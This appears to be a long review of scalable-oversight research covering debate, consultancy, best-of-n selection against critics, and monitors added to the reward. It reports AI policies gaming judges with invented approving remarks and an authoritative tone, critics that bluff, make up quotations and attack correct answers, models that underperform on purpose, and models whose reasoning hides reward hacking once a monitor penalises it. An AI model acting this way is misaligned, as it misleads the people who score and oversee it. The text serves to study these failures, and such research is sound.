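Participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people would have done about as well by accepting every answer without research. When the model was wrong, participants' confidence in its answer rose after they read it and rose again after their research. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the model. The suggestions didn't help much with this, since experts judged only 39% of them likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.

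In an earlier experiment by the same team, which included one-turn debates, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked with it were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also read its arguments for both answers. Stronger models could make this problem worse. The extended version of *Confirmation Bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, including when the consultants had been told to argue for the wrong answer.

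Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates with several turns. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Recchia, examined unstructured debates in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also studied longer debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 participants across all their human experiments. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of the participants in each group to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims over three turns each.

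Participants picked the true claim 41% of the time before the debate and 58% afterward. In a separate group with one consultant, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. When the researchers combined the votes of several people, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not help further.

These are real improvements, but 58% is not much better than guessing and would make a very noisy reward. This is also the easier kind of consultancy to beat, because the researchers assigned the consultant's answer.

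Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Most of the other judges showed no clear change. The larger AI judges were right much more often than people before the debate, so they had less to learn from it. Gemma's decline fits the idea that a judge needs some minimum ability before debate can help it.

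### When a few fact checks make things worse

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* tests whether debate works better when the judge can verify some of what the debaters say. The debates were about three fictional continents. Both debaters were copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and could read a page about the continent being debated. The judge couldn't read the page, but it could use another model to check whether the page supported particular statements.

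The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won, depending on how many statements the judge was allowed to check:

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which comes from 39. Giving the judges a few checks made both worse. The larger judge made no mistakes with 20 checks, but that sample was small.

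The transcripts show two ways the checks misled the judge. One was that the checking model sometimes rejected an essentially true statement by the honest debater. In one case, the page recorded that a government had paid a penalty. The judge asked whether it had paid "without dispute", and the checking model answered no because the page didn't mention whether there had been a dispute. This kind of error accounted for about 60% of the cases in which checks changed the larger judge's verdict from right to wrong.

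In other cases, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and concluded that the whole argument was better. About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors were of this kind. A better checking model could reduce the first problem, but the second is harder to fix because a dishonest debater can deliberately include true statements for the judge to check.

The theoretical protocols avoid this because the disputed step decides the whole debate. In the prime-counting example, the proposer loses if 9 isn't prime. In an ordinary argument, one confirmed fact may have little bearing on the conclusion, and the judge has to decide how much it matters.

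### Selecting answers against a critic

A judge can do well in all these tests and still fail once a policy is optimized for its approval. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, approximated this optimization with best-of-n sampling. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker judge then estimated the probability that each solution was right.

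With such a pool, they could calculate what best-of-n sampling would choose without generating anything new. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best by their score, best-of-n picks the one in position r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The top solution out of 50 has a 2% chance of being picked when n = 1, 18% when n = 10 and 33% when n = 20. Raising n therefore increases the pressure on the judge gradually.

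In nested best-of-n, the researchers apply this selection to both critiques and solutions. For each solution, they first favour the critiques that lower the judge's score the most. They then favour the solutions that score highest after this criticism. Suppose a judge gives a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.8, so selection without a critic favours the wrong one. Two critiques lower the wrong solution's score to 0.7 and 0.1, and two others lower the right solution's score to 0.7 and 0.5. Averaged over its critiques, the wrong solution scores 0.4 and the right one 0.6. With only the most damaging critique of each, the scores are 0.1 and 0.5. The critic corrects the choice in both cases, so selecting the most damaging critique doesn't change which solution is chosen in this example.

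The actual results were similar. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions and critiques for 28 problems, and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was the main judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic lowered approval and raised accuracy, both on these problems and on formal proofs in Lean. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of grid puzzles, the judge's score was already useful without a critic, and selecting by it raised accuracy by about 20 points.

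Selecting the most damaging critiques did not measurably improve on using ordinary ones, but the pool of critiques was too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers later found that more critiques helped mainly because averaging over them made the scores more reliable.

Rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. This differs from Elasky's result, perhaps because Arcadia's instructions forbade the critic to concede that a solution was right, and a proposer's reply is more useful when the critic attacks every solution. The proposers also did better with more thinking tokens, but on the programming problems and grid puzzles, debate helped more than extra thinking.

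### A persuasive counterexample

The programming critiques show what selection rewards. In one problem, a walker starts at the centre of a star with N arms, each M steps long, and moves at random. The task is to calculate the average number of steps needed to visit every point. The proposer guessed the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1), which gives the right answer, 20, for the sample case of two arms of length 2.

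In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on two arms of length 1, calculated an average of 6 steps and concluded that the formula happened to work there too. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated an average of 4 for the same case and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The true average is 5. The first step takes the walker to the end of one arm. From there, each two-step trip through the centre has an even chance of ending on the other arm, so reaching the other end takes 4 more steps on average. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails in this case, but the number it gave was wrong. It won because the judge accepted the definite contradiction it stated, and the same tactic could lead the judge to reject a correct formula.

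Critic selection helped on five of the ten programming problems, generally where the model could produce a counterexample in at least some of its critiques. Selection made the result worse on one problem where no critique contained a working counterexample. The critics also wrote without first reasoning in private, and they often listed and withdrew several flaws before finding a real one, which gave the judge less reason to believe them.

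### Exact play on images

Another 2026 experiment reused the images from the original debate proposal. Irving and colleagues had compared debate only with showing the judge random pixels, so their result didn't show that a second debater was necessary. The new experiment also compared debate with consultancy. The judge, a small neural network, had to classify each image from four of its 36 cells.

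In consultancy, one agent, the proposer, names a class, such as the digit 7, and reveals the four cells that make the judge most confident in it. In debate, a critic chooses two of the four cells and tries to lower that confidence. The experimenters used a program to find the best possible play against a fixed judge by checking every sequence of choices, rather than training the agents. The main measure was how often the proposer named the true class.

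The experiments varied the pressure on the judge with quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks actions by value and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it would be under random choice. More generally, the expected harm from any side effect is at most 1/q times what it would be under random choice. With q at 100%, the agent chooses at random, and as q approaches zero, it always takes the action that the judge scores highest.

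The first judge had learned to classify images from random cells and then stayed fixed. As the consultant became more selective, the judge's accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across all six versions of the image sets, because the consultant was finding rare combinations of cells that misled it. With debate, accuracy stayed within about 4 points of its starting level, and at full strength it was 5 to 23 points higher than with consultancy.

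Debate and consultancy have the same baseline, in which cells are chosen at random and the proposer names the class that the judge favours on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. Even at its best, debate was less than 3 points more accurate than this average. The critic mostly kept the proposer away from misleading combinations and added little information of its own. Less selective consultancy would have given almost the same protection.

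The experimenters then trained new judges on the cells the agents chose, updating each judge as the agents adapted to it. These judges could also see which class the proposer had named. The advantage of debate disappeared. On handwritten digits, the proposer was right about 94% of the time under both methods. On a harder set of clothing images, consultancy reached 75.5% and the best form of debate 76.2%. The judges had learned to mostly accept the proposer's claim, but to penalise the proposer when the cells contradicted it.

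The experiment doesn't test the main theoretical advantage of debate, because the agents showed evidence but gave no arguments. The judge lacked information about the image, whereas the complexity results concern a judge who lacks time to work through a long computation. Random evidence is also unusually helpful with images, since four random parts of a picture often suggest what it shows, while four random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it.

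Still, the result raises a problem for other comparisons, almost all of which use a judge untrained for its role. Debate may look better than consultancy only because it prevents a consultant from exploiting errors that the judge could have learned to avoid.

### What selection leaves out

Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers treat each question separately, so they can't show whether a trick that works on one question will spread to others, as Arcadia's researchers acknowledge. This matters because the most widely useful tricks increased most in Li's training experiments. These methods also miss tricks too rare to appear among 50 solutions, though a long training run could find and reinforce them.

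In another respect, selection is harsher than training, because it tests every candidate on the actual judge before choosing one. A participant in the forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared this to giving the consultant a perfect model of the judge. A trained policy must predict what the judge will like, and its mistakes may let honest answers succeed. Selection results can therefore overstate some kinds of exploitation and understate others.

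Even a judge whose accuracy hasn't improved can train a policy well if its scores favour right answers on average. Training would also change the critic, which could learn to invent flaws that the judge reliably believes, whereas selection can only choose among critiques that an unchanged model writes. Kenton and colleagues, who trained debaters in 2026, expect them to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what they can do.

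## Training experiments with debate

Only a few groups have trained language models to debate. Nearly all used an AI judge in both the debates and the baseline, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward models trained on human preferences.

### Early training with assigned answers

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about the QuALITY stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater had to defend the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on people's verdicts in earlier debates and consultancies. It was therefore a learned model of human judgement, but it had learned to pick the winner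 of an argument rather than to score how much people would like an output.

During training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, although it was never trained on these debates. A consultant trained to persuade the same judge became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve.

Trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training, while trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. Debaters who did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, a judge they had never trained against (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they had partly learned tricks specific to the training judge.

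The judge was right 68% of the time after reading a single consultant, 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and 77% after a debate. Most of the benefit therefore came from hearing both sides, and rebuttals contributed little. According to Arnesen and colleagues, an earlier attempt by Anthropic (2023), which also trained both debaters and judge, had not significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

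They caution that hiding a text from the judge may be a poor stand-in for a gap in reasoning ability. For that kind of gap, they point to Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 work on prover-verifier games, a related method for making a model's outputs easier to follow. Another limitation is that debaters had to defend assigned answers, so they couldn't learn to give better ones. The experiment therefore measured the judge's accuracy and not the policy's.

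### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues let the policy choose its own answers. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. They used mathematics problems similar to those in the AIME competition and set half aside for validation. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was overseeing a stronger one for most of training. A company that used its previous model to train the next would be in a similar position.

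In each debate, the proposer reasons in private and then writes a solution. The critic, the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a critique. The judge reads both and gives eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer is right. The proposer's reward r is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. For example, if six verdicts favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Each role supplies about half of every training batch, and both halves update the same weights.

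After training, the developers keep only the proposer's first answer. Kenton and colleagues explain that the developers therefore don't mind if the critic lies, as long as its attacks lead the proposer to write better solutions.

The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, in which the same judge graded the solution without a critique. The researchers trained a third policy by RLVR, with the answer key as its reward, to show roughly how well the model could do with an accurate judge. They used the answer key only for measurement with the other two policies.

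### The Matthews correlation coefficient

To track the judge, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the answer key:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 means every verdict is wrong. MCC always has the same sign as Youden's index, whose sign determines the direction of training in Rad's analysis.

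Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 78% and its MCC is 0.44. The policy then learns to be more persuasive without solving more problems, and the judge accepts 68 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls only to 71%, because most answers are still right and the judge accepts nearly all of them, but MCC falls to 0.15. The average reward rises from 0.78 to 0.95.

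### Higher accuracy that lasts

The policies reached these peaks on the validation problems:

| Reward used in training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise this as the share of the gap between the AI judge and the answer key that debate recovered:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

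The gain is only about 2 percentage points, and the estimate that debate recovered 45% of the gap depends on a single RLVR run. The estimate would have been 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated answers to the same problem as independent.

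The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so comparing peaks favors the baseline. In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the policy's accuracy declined while its reward kept rising. With debate, MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

The debate policy also learned more slowly. Its learning rate was a quarter of the baseline's, to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. An equally slow baseline might also have declined later, but the researchers don't report such a run. Slow learning probably doesn't fully explain why debate's accuracy held, though. When the researchers played earlier and later versions of the two roles against each other, neither role clearly improved after about 40% of the training. Accuracy levelled off at about the same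 time and then held, whereas the baseline's fell soon after its peak.

### What the policies learned

The baseline policy learned to add remarks from an imagined judge or critic approving its solutions. About 90% of its answers included such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also wrote in a very authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

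In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss keeps adding new ones. Nine letters arrive during the day, and the secretary has typed the eighth by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The policy reasoned that each of the first seven letters might or might not remain and that the ninth would come next, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. The judge repeated this reasoning and accepted it. The correct count is 704, because the secretary may already have typed the ninth letter, or it may arrive partway through the afternoon.

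Such persuasion works on almost any problem, the same property that made errors spread in Li's experiments. The DeepMind results also suggest that the ability to convince the judge transfers to new problems more easily than the ability to solve them. Rewards on training and validation problems stayed much closer together when they came from an AI judge than when they came from the answer key. Training on only a fifth of the problems made the judge's reward rise faster during training but lowered accuracy on new problems.

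With debate, the proposer still took shortcuts but didn't develop the baseline's other habits to the same degree. The critic learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. In one debate about the smallest possible value of an expression, the proposer calculated a lower bound and assumed some set of numbers reached it. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words why none could, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

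The critic also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. This occasionally won it a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority. Its default instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Late in training it rarely did, because it earned reward only by turning the judge against the proposer. Critics with more adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way.

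Training also overrode harmful instructions to the proposer. The researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes, but its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. They think ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is a mild test because they only prompted the model to be dishonest and didn't train dishonesty into its weights.

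### An extra round for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with the judge's private reasoning switched off and its written evaluation limited to 50 words, which left it able to solve hardly any problems itself. The baseline policy exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. With a reply, the policy was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply.

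Replies didn't help the normal judge, probably because its verdicts were already reliable. The extra round seems most useful to a judge that can't check the solution on its own.

The arguments were often poor. The critic bluffed, made up quotations from the solution and put its claims in bold or capital letters, and the proposer's replies became just as heated. Even so, the judge went back to examining mathematical details once it could read both sides. The result supports using an extra round to train the proposer, but the debates are not reliable explanations.

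### Why critiques need word limits

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won almost every debate because the judge tended to trust longer criticism. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly every solution, right and wrong answers earn almost the same reward, so the proposer has little to learn from.

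The critic has an advantage because it moves second. It can look for the weakest point in a finished solution, while the proposer has to write one that withstands any attack. This advantage is partly deliberate, since a solution that survives criticism is more likely to be right. But a critic that wins only because its critiques are long is exploiting the judge, as the baseline policy did.

The researchers solved the problem by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy followed a similar pattern under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Without some such restriction, they expect debate training to end in exploitation of the judge by default.

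A short critique may not be enough to explain a subtle error, so the length limit probably lets some wrong answers through. The limit also has to be tuned. A developer without an answer key can see when a critic wins every debate, but it is harder to tell when a critic wins somewhat too often, because many of the solutions could actually be wrong.

Besides length, another obstacle to useful criticism is the difficulty of convincing the judge. In a separate test, the team trained only the critic. When rewarded according to the answer key, it learned to classify solutions as right or wrong quite well, but it improved slowly when the reward depended on leading the judge to the correct verdict. This may be because the judge's verdicts were noisy or because the judge seldom changed its verdict.

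### Critics that attack correct answers

Wells and colleagues, whose concurrent experiment Kenton and colleagues discuss, got a less encouraging result. They also trained one model as both proposer and critic on mathematics problems, with an AI judge. The proposer's accuracy rose and, with a weak judge, ended between a baseline without a critic and RLVR, as they had hoped. But the judge's accuracy fell sharply in their longest debates because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

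The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When it had two turns, it learned to agree with the proposer in the first and attack in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge resisted longer but showed the same trend.

A policy can improve while its judge becomes less accurate, as long as the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, which makes it correct 84% of the time. A more aggressive critic then lowers these acceptance rates to 40% and 10%, and the judge is correct only 50% of the time. The gap between the two rates has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 30, so training still favours right solutions, but more weakly. If the critic persuaded the judge to reject everything, training would no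 longer favour them.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, or the untrained policy |
| Problems | Similar to AIME | Harder questions from the MATH dataset |
| Maximum critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Policy's accuracy | Rises and holds | Rises |
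| Judge's verdicts | Stay reliable for longer | Get worse |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH questions, and they believe this is why Wells and colleagues restricted the length of its reasoning. Because the model had so little left to learn about mathematics or criticism, training may have rewarded persuasion instead. The DeepMind team also used more capable models and trained all of the policy's weights.

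Word limits may matter just as much. Like the critic in the other experiment, the DeepMind critic dominated when its critiques could be long. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive. Wells and colleagues also based their main comparison on a single run of each kind, and they had put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the baseline.

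### Pairwise comparisons, numbered steps and frozen critics

The DeepMind team tried several other ways to protect the judge. In the pairwise version, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, which received a reward of 1 while the other received 0. The researchers hoped that a correct solution would help the judge recognize an incorrect one. Instead, the policy exploited this judge faster than it exploited the baseline judge. The judge's preference often depended on things other than correctness, and when both solutions were wrong, one of them still earned the full reward.

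This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the preference-based scoring used in RLHF, but it uses a prompted AI judge rather than a reward model fitted to human choices. It was also a preliminary run, so it doesn't establish that reward models are easier to exploit than single AI grades.

Another version required the proposer to write numbered steps of limited length, so the judge could check them one by one. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The researchers suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics. Unlike process supervision, this method gave no separate reward for each step.

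In preliminary experiments, debate did no better than the baseline, and sometimes did worse, when the judge could declare a draw or when the critic was a fixed outside model. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must be trained alongside the proposer. This appears to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, in which an unoptimised critic worked about as well as one whose most damaging critiques were selected.

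The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together amount to a more elaborate fixed judge, which a policy can learn to exploit given enough training. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions may not be enough optimisation for that to happen. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic might help only once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one. With selection, a trick that works on one problem also doesn't carry over to the next, whereas the DeepMind baseline used the same trick in nearly every answer.

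A fixed critic may also fall behind as the proposer improves, whereas a critic trained with the proposer shares its weights and gains the same mathematical skill. But Kenton and colleagues give no figures for the fixed critics, and Arcadia Alignment had too few critiques to detect a small benefit from selecting them. Nobody has compared fixed and trained critics on the same problems under both methods.

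Results from a different design support training the critic. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one requirement that an output probably fails, such as a particular software test, and an external validator checks the claim. The critic earns reward only if the output really fails, so it can't win through persuasion. Wu and colleagues (2026) report that trained critics worked better than fixed ones, and that the method produced more accurate text and code than methods based on reward models. More accurate outputs are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The method also needs a reliable validator, but where one exists, it removes the main weakness of the DeepMind critic.

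### A failed test of prover-estimator debate

In the DeepMind experiment, the critic comments on a whole solution. The theoretical protocols instead split a claim into smaller parts until the judge can decide one of them. Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, in which the proposer divides a claim into subclaims and the critic estimates how likely each is to be true.

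The experiments used questions about the QuALITY stories. The proposer and the critic both started from a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, and a much stronger model checked the final subclaims. The critic was trained to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between its estimated probability that a claim is true and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). An estimate of 0.8 for a true claim scores 0.04, while an estimate of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The proposer was trained with GRPO and rewarded for finding subclaims that the critic misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

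Neither the proposer nor the critic clearly improved. The critic's scores fluctuated widely, and its accuracy stayed at about 60%. The proposer's reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate after training a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the critic gave estimates close to 50% even though it could read the story.

Guan and Hou interpret this as a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that training hardly changed the proposer, so the experiment can't show where the incentives would eventually lead it. The KL divergence between the proposer and its starting model stayed almost flat, and the proposer was scheduled for an update only every fifth iteration, or about 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations.

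The model may also have been too weak for the task. The theorem assumes that an honest proposer can divide a claim into relevant subclaims and answer them, and that the critic can make good estimates. If a model can't yet do these things, training has little good behaviour to reinforce. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained for somewhat longer, didn't do better. But even the larger one was trained for only 120 iterations, which took four days, so the effect of much longer training is unknown.

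Guan and Hou list the small models and shallow debates among their experiment's limitations, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. They propose first checking that the final verdicts are consistent and the subclaims coherent, then training the critic alone before training both roles together. Their experiment shows how capable a model must be before this kind of debate can begin to work.

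### Planting flaws in the overseer

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes an experiment that separates the judge's mistakes by cause. The task is a simplified version of Codenames, a word-guessing game. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gives a clue, and a fixed program guesses the words closest in meaning to the clue. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses before it reaches a bad one.

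The experimenters wrote overseer programs with known flaws. A negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words when predicting the score. A biased one considered all four but treated two as only half as similar to the clue as they were. With a critic, the policy first lists the good words its clue should lead to. The critic then claims that the guesser will pick some bad word before one of these, and the overseer checks that claim.

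In some runs, the experimenters also gave the policy extra reward for outputs that the flawed overseer rated higher than a flawless one would. The table shows the true scores after training:

| Overseer | No critic | Critic | No critic, deception rewarded | Critic, deception rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.87 |
| Negligent | 2.78 | 2.95 | 1.73 | 2.87 |
| Biased | 2.69 | 2.60 | 1.46 | 2.40 |

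The critic fully compensated for the overseer's negligence, because the overseer no longer had to find the dangerous words itself. This result follows from how the experimenters wrote the programs, so it illustrates a mechanism and doesn't show that real judges will benefit as much. The critic couldn't correct the overseer's bias, since the overseer still misjudged the words the critic pointed out, but it reduced the damage when the policy had a reason to deceive. With a flawless overseer, training with a critic gave a slightly lower score and took much more computation.

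The same distinction helps explain the DeepMind results. When a judge misses a skipped step, a critic can help by pointing it out. But the judge was also biased toward long or emphatic criticism, which the critic learned to exploit. Word limits, imposed from outside the debate, addressed that bias.

### Models that avoid improving

All these methods assume that training will find and reinforce better behaviour, but a model that engages in exploration hacking never tries that behaviour. Brown, Kirch and colleagues built models to underperform on health questions and measured how quickly debate training corrected them.

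Their first experiment trained only a critic. A fixed model lied on half of the questions, and the critic had to say whether it agreed with each answer. Beforehand, the researchers had taught the critic to accept lies about health, although it could answer the same questions correctly when asked directly. The critic always received a reward of 1 for exposing a lie. For accepting a lie about health, it received 0 with probability c and 1 otherwise, so exposing the lie earned c more on average. With c = 0.1, this advantage was a tenth of what a perfect judge would give.

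At the start, the critic caught about 8% of the lies about health. After more than 6,000 training steps with a perfect judge, it caught about 74% and was still improving, while a critic without the harmful habit had levelled off near 90%. The first critic lagged further behind when the judge was weaker. Two AI judges corrected the first critic slightly less well than simulated judges that caught the same share of lies, possibly because an AI judge misses the same lies every time and so never penalizes the critic for accepting them.

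In the second experiment, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model debated itself on exam questions. The researchers first taught it to answer everything wrongly, then instructed it to keep underperforming only on health questions, about 14% of the training set. Accuracy recovered well on the other subjects but much more slowly on health questions, and longer debates slowed the recovery on health questions further.

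The debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions than on others, and the judges usually penalised their attempts to underperform, so they weren't successfully colluding. The main cause was that improvement on other subjects no longer carried over to health. Training on the other subjects alone restored accuracy on health questions almost completely when the instruction was absent, but barely helped when it was present.

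This explains why the DeepMind team could override its harmful instructions so easily. Those instructions applied to every problem, so every training step worked against them. Training does little to directly correct an instruction that affects only a rare subject. When Brown and colleagues drew half of the training questions from health, both groups recovered at the same rate. They could choose health because they knew the model was underperforming there, which a developer usually wouldn't know.

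## Training experiments that add a cheating detector to the reward

A cheating detector, also called a monitor, only has to recognise signs of cheating or deception, whereas a debate critic has to find the flaw in an answer and convince the judge of it. The detector may be a program that searches for suspicious commands, a language model that reads the policy's work, or a small classifier run on the policy's internal activity. Developers can use its warnings to lower the reward, to decide which training labels need closer review, or to control which parts of the model learn from an answer.

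### Why a penalty can teach concealment

The simplest use is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever the detector raises a flag:

average reward = s − λ · d

The average reward is s − λd, where s is the share of attempts that earn the main reward, d is the share that the detector flags, and λ is the penalty per flag. Suppose honest work succeeds 60% of the time and the detector wrongly flags 5% of it, while cheating always earns the main reward. With λ = 2, honest work averages 0.5. A cheat that the detector catches 90% of the time averages −0.8, so training discourages it. But a cheat that it catches only 10% of the time averages 0.8, more than honest work.

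Raising the penalty has limited benefit. The penalty must exceed 8 for honest work to earn more than the rarely caught cheat, and at that level false alarms cut the average reward for honest work below 0.2. If the detector flags a cheat less often than it flags honest work, raising the penalty makes cheating relatively more attractive. A policy can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without being caught, and a developer can't tell from the reward alone which of these it has learned.

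### Penalising written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and plans to take a shortcut often appear there. Developers can therefore look for cheating in the reasoning, and may be tempted to penalise it there. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a penalty in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). According to Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, a monitor read the policy's reasoning during reinforcement learning and penalised plans to hack the reward. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, a result that Baker and colleagues call obfuscated reward hacking.

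Google later found a similar effect by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts reached a model's written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the case, a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes on a forum page, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

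As a rough calculation, if the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. How often the model used hacking-related terms was therefore a misleading measure of the run, because it would have shown a large improvement.

In a comparable run after Google had ended the exposure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Models can also learn to hack without mentioning it when there is no such penalty. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models learned to hack while their reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. These models were trained with a KL penalty, which discourages divergence from the starting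 model. Perhaps the starting model rarely wrote about hacking, so the KL penalty discouraged such remarks. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward therefore removes one cause of concealment but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is honest.

### Sending suspicious answers to closer review

Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), a method from the research organisation FAR.AI, applies the detector at an earlier stage, when developers label the preference data for a reward model. It assumes two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers often prefer a plausible lie to the truth, while expensive ones can tell the difference. The method has four steps:

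1. Expensive labellers mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive, and developers train a lie detector on these labels.
2. The detector scores the answers in the remaining data and flags any above a chosen threshold.
3. Expensive labellers review the flagged answers, and cheap labellers judge the rest.
4. The resulting preferences train a reward model for ordinary RLHF.

Cundy and Gleave tested SOLiD on DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 examples they generated with language models. In one example, an app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The example has two prepared answers, one admitting the incident and one denying it. The detector is a linear classifier that takes as input the internal activity halfway through the model's layers at the end of the answer.

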